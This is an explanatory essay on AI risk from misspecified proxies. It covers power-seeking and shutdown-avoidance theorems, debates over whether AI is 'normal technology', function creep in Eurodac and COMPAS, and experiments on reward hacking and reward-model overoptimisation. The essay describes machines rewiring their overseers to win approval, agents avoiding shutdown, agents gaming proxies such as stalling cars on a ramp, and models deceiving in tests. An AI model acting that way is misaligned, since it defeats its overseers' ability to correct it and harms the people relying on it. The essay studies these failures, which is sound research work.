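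Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has often corrected the view that he expected machines to misunderstand people. In a later note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he says it is "obviously false" that he predicted great difficulty in getting a superintelligence to understand human values. The difficulty he had in mind was giving it the right goals.

An engineer might therefore program the machine to do what people mean. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the engineer could get this instruction wrong as well. For example, if the goal is to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the machine might satisfy them more by rewiring their brains than by making any change to the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on how the engineer builds the check. If approval is another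 quantity to maximize, tampering with the people who give it is one way to get more. If the machine has to obtain approval before it can take any action, the check prevents it from tampering with them without approval. The second design is safer, provided that the machine can't get around the check.

Language models have strengthened the objection in one respect. An older worry was that engineers would have to specify a machine's goals before it could understand what they meant. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith notes that current AIs first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Later training can then build on those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system may know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but it is easier to make a machine honest if it already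 has the concept.

### "Why wouldn't you just …?"

Pinker's other premise was that the people in these stories behave foolishly. Kaufman had made a related complaint in 2017, after talking with people who doubted that superintelligence deserved priority and wanted an example of what could go wrong. He collected five published examples and found each "kind of silly". They included the paperclip maker, Turry, a machine that uses every available resource to calculate digits of pi, and a system that plans research on Parkinson's disease and might fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere.

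The remaining example comes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A pharmaceutical company tells its algorithms to reduce the incidence of cancer, and they design a drug that prevents it very effectively. Years later, after almost everybody has taken the drug, a hidden timer in it releases a poison. People die before they are old enough to develop cancer, so cancer rates fall to zero. Cancer incidence has the same flaw as a proxy as the spam score that rewards a filter for blocking everything.

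Kaufman objects that all the examples invite questions beginning "but why wouldn't you just". Critics can ask why the company wouldn't just count deaths as well as cancers, or why the engineers wouldn't just keep Turry off the internet. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer, "Don't build one", is an extreme version. Kaufman thinks critics are much less willing to engage when every example has such an opening. By contrast, he finds it very easy to describe what could happen with other existential risks. He does not conclude that the danger is imaginary, and he ends by asking somebody to write a better example.

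In an invented disaster, the correction looks obvious partly because the author has to tell readers what the goal left out. On a real project, nobody points out the omission beforehand. Adding a penalty for lost mail was an easy repair to the spam score, but the penalty still treated a newsletter as equal in importance to a job offer.

This reply explains why the examples sound silly, but it also limits what they can prove. If every clearly described mistake has an obvious correction, no invented example can show that competent people would overlook a mistake, so the evidence has to come from systems people have built. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise the same issue about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, writing that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence. Barnett and his coauthors have a stake in the matter, since their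 critics say their work will destroy the world.

### Theorems about seeking power

Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics instead of stories, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known attempts. Thorstad accepts that power and money would help with many goals, but he denies that we can infer from this what an agent will do. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

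The earlier of the two models, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, divides the universe into regions. An agent scores each region, tries to maximize the total, and can move resources between regions. If it is indifferent to a region, it will take resources from there whenever it can use them to increase its score elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. For example, if the condition of the region where people live can change the total by at most 100 points, a plan that strips that region and gains 150 points elsewhere would still raise the total.

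Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding up coffee beans every morning, which he does because he cares little about their welfare. The designers in the model also decide how much the human region matters, and they could easily give it a large weight. If the agent lost 1,000 points for stripping the region, the plan above would no longer be worthwhile. If the weight were large enough, the agent would instead move resources into the region.

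However, a large weight protects only what the score measures. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the regions contain bits and the agent wants as many as possible set to 1. If the human region has a high weight, the agent sets many of its bits to 1 and burns the rest for energy, regardless of what the people there would have preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that human preferences are complicated and that the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad replies that these claims are important but that the theorems do not support them.

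The second model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns shutdown. A much smaller version shows how the reasoning works. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay indefinitely. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of them, so a patient agent does better by entering the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, that for most ways of rearranging the rewards it is better to keep more options open. They also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

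Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has four states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the possible arrangements. By the same counting, most agents would go there and stay, which would give their designers a simple way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, and so avoid it, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result is unpersuasive for the same reason.

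Counting possible rewards also ignores that designers choose them. A person who meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her, and most ways of rearranging the values of those acts favour something other than helping. Thorstad points out that this gives no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

He criticises the first of the four conditions, that the proxy omits what people care about. He explicitly sets aside doubts about whether AI agents optimise goals at all, which are closer to Grace's objection to the second condition. The theorems assume agents with little or no concern for people, or rewards that nobody chose with care, so they cannot show that engineers will build such agents.

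A defender can accept this and still find the theorems useful as warnings about careless design. Thorstad allows that we may learn from them that "some judgment should be applied" in designing artificial agents, and Omohundro similarly concludes in his abstract that intelligent systems "will need to be carefully designed". They differ mainly over how important this warning is. Thorstad wants a separate argument that choosing a safe reward is difficult, and neither theorem provides one.

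### How far this protects an ordinary program

The objections of Broersen and Grace are enough to dismiss Musk's scenario for an ordinary spam filter, no matter how badly its owner has chosen the score. The filter is still just as likely to lose wanted mail.

This protection lasts only while the program's actions and model stay limited, and only if the designers described those limits correctly. In 2019, Pinker described AI as systems that map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs without reasoning in steps. That description still fits a spam filter, but not a general-purpose agent that plans and uses tools. People can also remove a program's limits. The chess algorithm in Broersen's drone could be the same one that ran harmlessly on a phone before somebody connected it to the weapons.

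## The view that people, not programs, widen the scope

A chess program can control weapons only if someone connects it to them, and some writers think the debate about AI risk should pay more attention to that person. They accept that narrow systems do harm, but they trace it to badly chosen measures and to institutions that use a system for decisions its makers never had in mind.

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. The risks they consider most important, including mass surveillance and entrenched discrimination, come from people and organisations using AI "to advance their own interests". Such harm does not require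 a powerful optimiser. They helped compile a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk prediction, and most used decades-old statistical techniques.

### Would anyone deploy a literal-minded machine?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine like the paperclip maker would ever gain much power. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before an organisation trusts it with consequential decisions. A system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense "would fail these earlier tests".

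Suppose somebody asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. This argument depends only on the owners noticing the misreading while the damage is still small, whereas Pinker's relied on the machine being too intelligent to misread a request.

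Self-driving cars provide some evidence for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped Waymo succeed, but concede that market forces worked less well for social-media feeds, where harm is much harder to trace to a product.

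A machine might also behave well in tests and badly once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals and add defences outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

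The most detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, questions whether organisations are so careful. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Two days before the group began writing, the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, with an instruction to avoid political correctness. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project concludes that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. It also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this practice has mostly bypassed hospitals' formal procedures.

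The Grok episode supports part of each side's case. People wrote the instruction and skipped the testing, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where harm comes from. But the company released Grok to the public before withdrawing it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the failure appearing before release.

Noticing failures also helps only if people can survive the early ones. The AI Futures Project thinks there may be "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. It supports external controls while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would contain a superintelligence working against its owners. It also rejects the category of speculative risk, pointing out that forecasters disagree widely even about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative.

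In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman is sympathetic to the essay but objects to the word "normal". When an older program did something unexpected, a programmer could look for the mistake in the instructions. Large AI systems extrapolate from billions of documents, and their behaviour is harder to explain. For about a day in May 2025, Grok answered most questions with debunked claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about the weather. If a small change in a system's instructions can change its behaviour this much, its record in less critical work is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

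In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the AI Futures Project's reply to them mostly talks past them. They restate their central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The distinction between development and deployment works well for a spam filter, which affects nobody's mail until somebody installs it, but an agent that can reach the internet during testing could cause harm before it is deployed.

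Their original essay also contains an example of testing that failed. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in validation it got credit for predicting cases that a doctor had already recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it also shows that a flawed system can pass a test that has the same flaw.

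### A health-care algorithm that did its job

A similar problem affected software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

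The hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest health needs. As a proxy for need, the program uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

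Obermeyer and colleagues had access that outside researchers rarely get: they could see the program's inputs, objective and scores, and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample consisted of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

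The program predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, costing an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including difficulty in reaching care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Whatever the causes, a program that predicts costs accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

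To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3 per cent.

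| Program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group was sicker but had lower total costs, so a hospital mainly interested in saving money might still prefer one of the cost measures.

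The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The original program kept to its task of turning insurance claims into a score, and nobody had given it a new use. It is therefore strong evidence that a badly chosen measure can do harm at scale, but it is not an example of function creep. The study is also limited as evidence of harm, because it measured who would be selected, not how much health the patients who missed out lost as a result.

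Routine checks were poorly suited to finding this problem. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. Cost was the proxy, not the true objective, so a program could do well on this test while ranking patients' needs badly. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

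### What makes a new use function creep

The other part of this view concerns people who put an existing system to a new use. Hundreds of publications a year criticise function creep, but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found no paper analysing the concept itself. He asked why writers call some expansions "function creep" and others "innovation".

Function creep, as Koops defines it, changes a data-processing system's "proper activity" in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it makes the system a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if people treat it as more of the same. For Koops, the problem is partly the change itself and partly that people do not acknowledge how large it is, so they never have the debate it calls for.

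The British telecoms company BT, for example, installed a filter called Cleanfeed to block child pornography. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* (2012) recounts that once the system was in place, it was easy to use it to block Newzbin2, a very different type of site. The filter still blocked sites on a list, but its purpose had changed from stopping one exceptional type of material to blocking sites more generally.

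Koops proposes regularly reviewing what a system does and requiring anyone who changes it to explain why the new use fits its purpose. Kornweitz thinks this puts too much faith in controlling a system's functions. EU data protection law already restricts the reuse of personal data for incompatible purposes, but police and intelligence agencies can often override the restriction on security grounds.

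Kornweitz also describes a case in which a possible new use caused alarm before anybody had changed the system. The UN World Food Programme keeps a biometric database of aid recipients. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that their government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States. The World Food Programme says Palantir had no access to the database. Koops's definition does not cover this case because the system's activity had not changed, but the workers still had reason to be afraid.

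### Asylum seekers' fingerprints

The EU set up Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to determine which member state should examine each application and to stop people applying in several countries. In May 2012, the European Commission proposed letting police search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Techdirt called the proposal "classic function creep", and the EU adopted it in 2013.

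Elected governments and legislators made this change openly, so it was not imperceptible in the everyday sense. It fits Koops's definition only if they failed to recognise that they were turning an administrative database into a police one. The computer's task barely changed, since it still compared fingerprints, but success at matching two clean sets of prints taken at asylum offices does not establish accuracy at matching a smudged partial print from a crime scene.

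The new use also affects people unequally, even if every match is correct. If an asylum seeker and a citizen without a police record both leave fingerprints on a door, Eurodac can help police identify only the asylum seeker. Menezes Queiroz (2019), in *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law*, argues that developments in such databases encourage the authorities to treat asylum seeking, irregular migration and crime as one problem. This is a legal argument about how the system classifies people, not a count of wrongful arrests or other individual injuries.

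### A risk score at sentencing

COMPAS is a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing further crimes. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by its maker, equivant, describes it as a tool for decisions about treatment and supervision. In Wisconsin, a report prepared for the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The report warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution nevertheless asked the judge to use them, and the judge cited them, along with other factors, in ruling out probation.

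Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The opinion begins with a 2007 resolution in which the country's chief justices supported sentencing practices that would reduce reoffending, so interest in such tools went well beyond one judge. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when deciding, for example, whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community or what the conditions of probation should be. But it called the tool a "poor fit" for determining the length and severity of a sentence, according to the legal software company CloudNine. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community has largely decided on prison.

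The court also noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports. Even with a well-calibrated score, a judge could not work out from a prediction of crime how many years in prison a person deserves, though a high score might be a good reason to offer that person more help and supervision.

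The case does not establish that the score lengthened Loomis's sentence, because the court accepted that other, independent factors supported the judge's decision. The court also acknowledged evidence, including an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, that raised concerns about how COMPAS's risk factors correlate with race. Those concerns would apply to treatment decisions too, but a mistaken score can harm a person much more at sentencing.

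### A rival explanation or a missing step?

Human decisions explain the Eurodac and COMPAS cases without appeal to instrumental subgoals. Neither system had an objective that new uses would serve, or any means of seeking them. If the thought experiments were meant to explain most of the harm that existing narrow systems do, these cases would be strong evidence against them.

But people also do some of the widening in the thought experiments. Turry's engineers connected it to the internet, and somebody had to arm Broersen's drone. In those stories, function creep enables a machine to take actions that can cause harm. It can also make a proxy misspecified even if nobody edits the program. COMPAS's estimate of reoffending may be a reasonable guide to who needs supervision but a bad one to how long a sentence should be, because changing the use also changes the true objective.

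Neither change brought Eurodac or COMPAS closer to Omohundro's chess robot. Eurodac still compares fingerprints and COMPAS still produces a score, however much weight police or judges give to the results. An institution could misuse such systems for decades without either becoming able to resist being switched off. Widening the scope is more dangerous when it gives the program itself new actions, for example when an owner lets a mail filter send replies.

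Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stop such widening before it becomes catastrophic. The health-care algorithm partly supports this, because the manufacturer cooperated once it knew about the problem, and a new measure removed most of the bias. But researchers needed unusual access to the data to find the problem, and they found it after the program was in use across the country. That may be soon enough for a harm that accumulates gradually and that people can partly undo, but it would have been too late in Turry's story.

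## Does pursuing a proxy harder make the outcome worse?

A faulty proxy sometimes becomes more dangerous as a system pursues it more thoroughly, as in the stories about chess robots and paperclip makers. Ordinary random error in a proxy does not have this effect. The outcome depends largely on how extreme the errors can be, what the proxy leaves out, and how many different outcomes the system can bring about.

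Whether the outcome is worse also depends on what it is compared with. An option can be worse than its score suggested and still be much better than what the owner had before. The owner would have done better not to run the system only if the result is worse than that starting point.

### Ordinary noise and extreme errors

A hypothetical program chooses among 1,000 designs for an advertisement. The designs' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program cannot measure these values directly, so it uses a proxy equal to the true value plus noise that is independent of the true value and follows the same distribution.

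On average, the design with the highest score gets about 4.6 on the proxy and has a true value of about 2.3. Half of the winning score is luck, so an owner who takes it literally will be disappointed. The search has still helped a great deal, because a design picked at random would be worth 0 on average. With a million designs, the winner would average about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 in true value, so searching harder increases the disappointment but also improves the outcome.

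Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When the true value and the noise both have an average of zero, it reduces to:

expected true value = proxy score × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true value and N is the variance of the noise. When V and N are equal, half of the score is real. When N is nine times V, only a tenth is. This fraction is never negative, so a higher score always means a better option on average.

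This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being rare. Suppose the proxy is a count of clicks, and a fault in the counter occasionally adds several hundred to a design's total, regardless of the design's quality. Among 1,000 designs, the winner will probably be one that benefited from the fault. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed.

The standard Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with extreme values so common that it has no average. If the noise follows this distribution, choosing the higher-scoring of two designs still gains about 0.24 in true value. With 1,000 designs, the winning score is typically in the hundreds, but the winner's true value averages less than 0.01, so the larger search removes nearly all of the gain.

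Even so, the program does no worse than if it had picked a design at random. It does worse than that only if the large errors tend to favour bad options, as they would if the counter overcounted clicks on misleading advertisements. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work on these cases by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi. Optimisation tends to remain useful when the true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier by comparison, optimisation first becomes useless and can then become harmful.

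Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves much of them unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, since nobody can write down the true objective. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the tail is heavy. The mathematical proofs also cover only particular families of distributions.

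### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer could avoid these problems with what Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable proxy, which never ranks a worse option above a better one. In formal terms, there are no two available policies (rules for choosing actions), π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. Ties are allowed.

The cleaning robot described earlier meets this standard when its score counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, provided it simply cleans each room or leaves it. It fails once the robot can act at random, because a policy with a lower score can then be worth more to the owner. If the robot always cleans only the attic, it scores 1 and the result is worth 1 to the owner. If it does nothing on one day in ten, chosen at random, and otherwise cleans the bedroom and kitchen, its score averages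 0.9 but the result is worth an average of 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same is true if only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite set of policies that differ in what they do, at least one useful proxy is always unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly, but this does not guarantee that a designer will find it.

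Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if people treat it as a proxy for their broad values. Their definition counts any case in which the proxy and those values rank two policies in opposite orders, even if no optimiser would ever encounter it. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would still make its reward hackable. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

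*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives a later definition that is closer to what an owner would want to know. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for a repaired proxy. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues' definition requires, because the policy that scores best on the repaired proxy only has to match the base policy's true reward or exceed it.

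### What the score leaves out

Optimisation can do harm even when a proxy's errors are not random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy omits some of the things people value. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them.

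The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designer finds diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

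The table works through one possible course of events, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system loses a little diversity and well-being and gains a lot of revenue and engagement, which is a good trade. Later, each further gain is smaller and requires a larger loss. The proxy rises throughout, but the true value peaks at 20 and ends below its starting point.

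Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much larger than this. Under their assumptions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The first assumption is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that the system keeps optimising until it approaches the highest possible proxy score. The third is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This third assumption does not hold in the table, where diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero and the total loss is only 1.9.

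The loss also disappears if the system cannot change what the proxy omits, because every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true value. Much narrow software is roughly in this position. A spam filter's score does not account for the owner's house or health, but the filter has almost no effect on either. It can lose wanted mail, but no more than it receives. The theorem becomes more relevant as a system affects more of what its score omits.

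### What experiments have found

In 2022, two groups measured how outcomes change as systems optimise a proxy harder. The systems they used are old and small by current standards, but the results still influence the debate.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable in several ways, such as giving them larger neural networks, longer training and more precise actions. With five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly because the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

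In one traffic simulation, the true objective was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

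A proxy can correlate positively with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking, as happened in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined. Designers therefore can't rely on correlation alone to spot a bad proxy. A correlation describes the behaviour an agent has shown so far, and may not hold for a strategy that only a larger network discovers.

The count of five depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A patient who could afford the insulin might consider this an improvement.

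Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied language models trained with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labelled pairs to train and test smaller reward models as proxies. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against these proxies.

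The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. One method of optimisation was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The first term gives a steady gain, while the second gives a loss that grows with the square of the distance. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its scores over many rounds, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

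Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because under the noise formula the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data were usually better, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

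Gao and colleagues also found a result that seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger model started with better answers and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that capability makes no difference. They also expected that their formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

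*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results well. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers was not the only cause.

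Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation for current models, which they present as a hypothesis. Any practical evaluator gives the same score to some answers of different quality, such as a valid proof and a convincing but fabricated one. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They apply this even to automatic checks of code and mathematics, which may confirm that a final answer is right without checking how the model reached it. The hypothesis does not predict how much harm a particular flaw will cause.

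### When the loss becomes a catastrophe

Pursuing a proxy can have minor consequences, such as long-winded answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and ask when a misspecified objective would lead to catastrophe.

In the model, an outcome is a complete course of events, such as everything that happens to a power grid while an AI system manages its software. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy reward, which also scores outcomes, before knowing which environment the agent will face. The environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

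Marklund and colleagues call an expected true reward catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, which they set between two levels. The upper level, V₀, is the starting level, the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower level, V̄, is the best expected true reward from optimizing an arbitrary goal, and they assume it is close to zero and well below V₀. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward is much more dangerous than the untrained one because it has the skill to rearrange the world to pursue it.

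The other important quantity is an outcome's attainability, which is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments that might be real.

Theorem 1 states how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward if the agent's expected performance is to reach the safety threshold:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, b)

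Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and b is a baseline term equal to V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent optimises the best arbitrary goal. D measures how far the threshold is from the baseline:

D(V†, b) = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. The table shows the minimum information for three levels of attainability, and for a much lower baseline.

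| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum when b = 0.01 | Minimum when b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Always attainable | 2.3 bits | 5.6 bits |
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 5,600 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 5.6 million bits |

These are lower bounds. A proxy with less information cannot reach the threshold on average, but one with more information may still be unsafe.

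Attainability has such a large effect because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable and the designer describes a single safe one, the agent almost certainly cannot produce it. The agent will then pursue the attainable outcome with the highest score, even though the designer has given it no reliable information about the attainable outcomes. The designer must identify about a million safe outcomes to be reasonably confident that at least one is attainable.

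A spam filter is at the other extreme. It can always either deliver or block a message, and these are the only two outcomes, so the factor 1/p is 1. The baseline would also be far above 0.01, because even an arbitrary goal would favour the right action for about half of all messages. Pursuing the wrong goal skilfully is then hardly worse than acting at random, so the filter cannot cause the kind of catastrophe the theorem describes. An agent that can rewrite a power company's software faces far more possible outcomes, and its designer cannot foresee which of them it will be able to reach.

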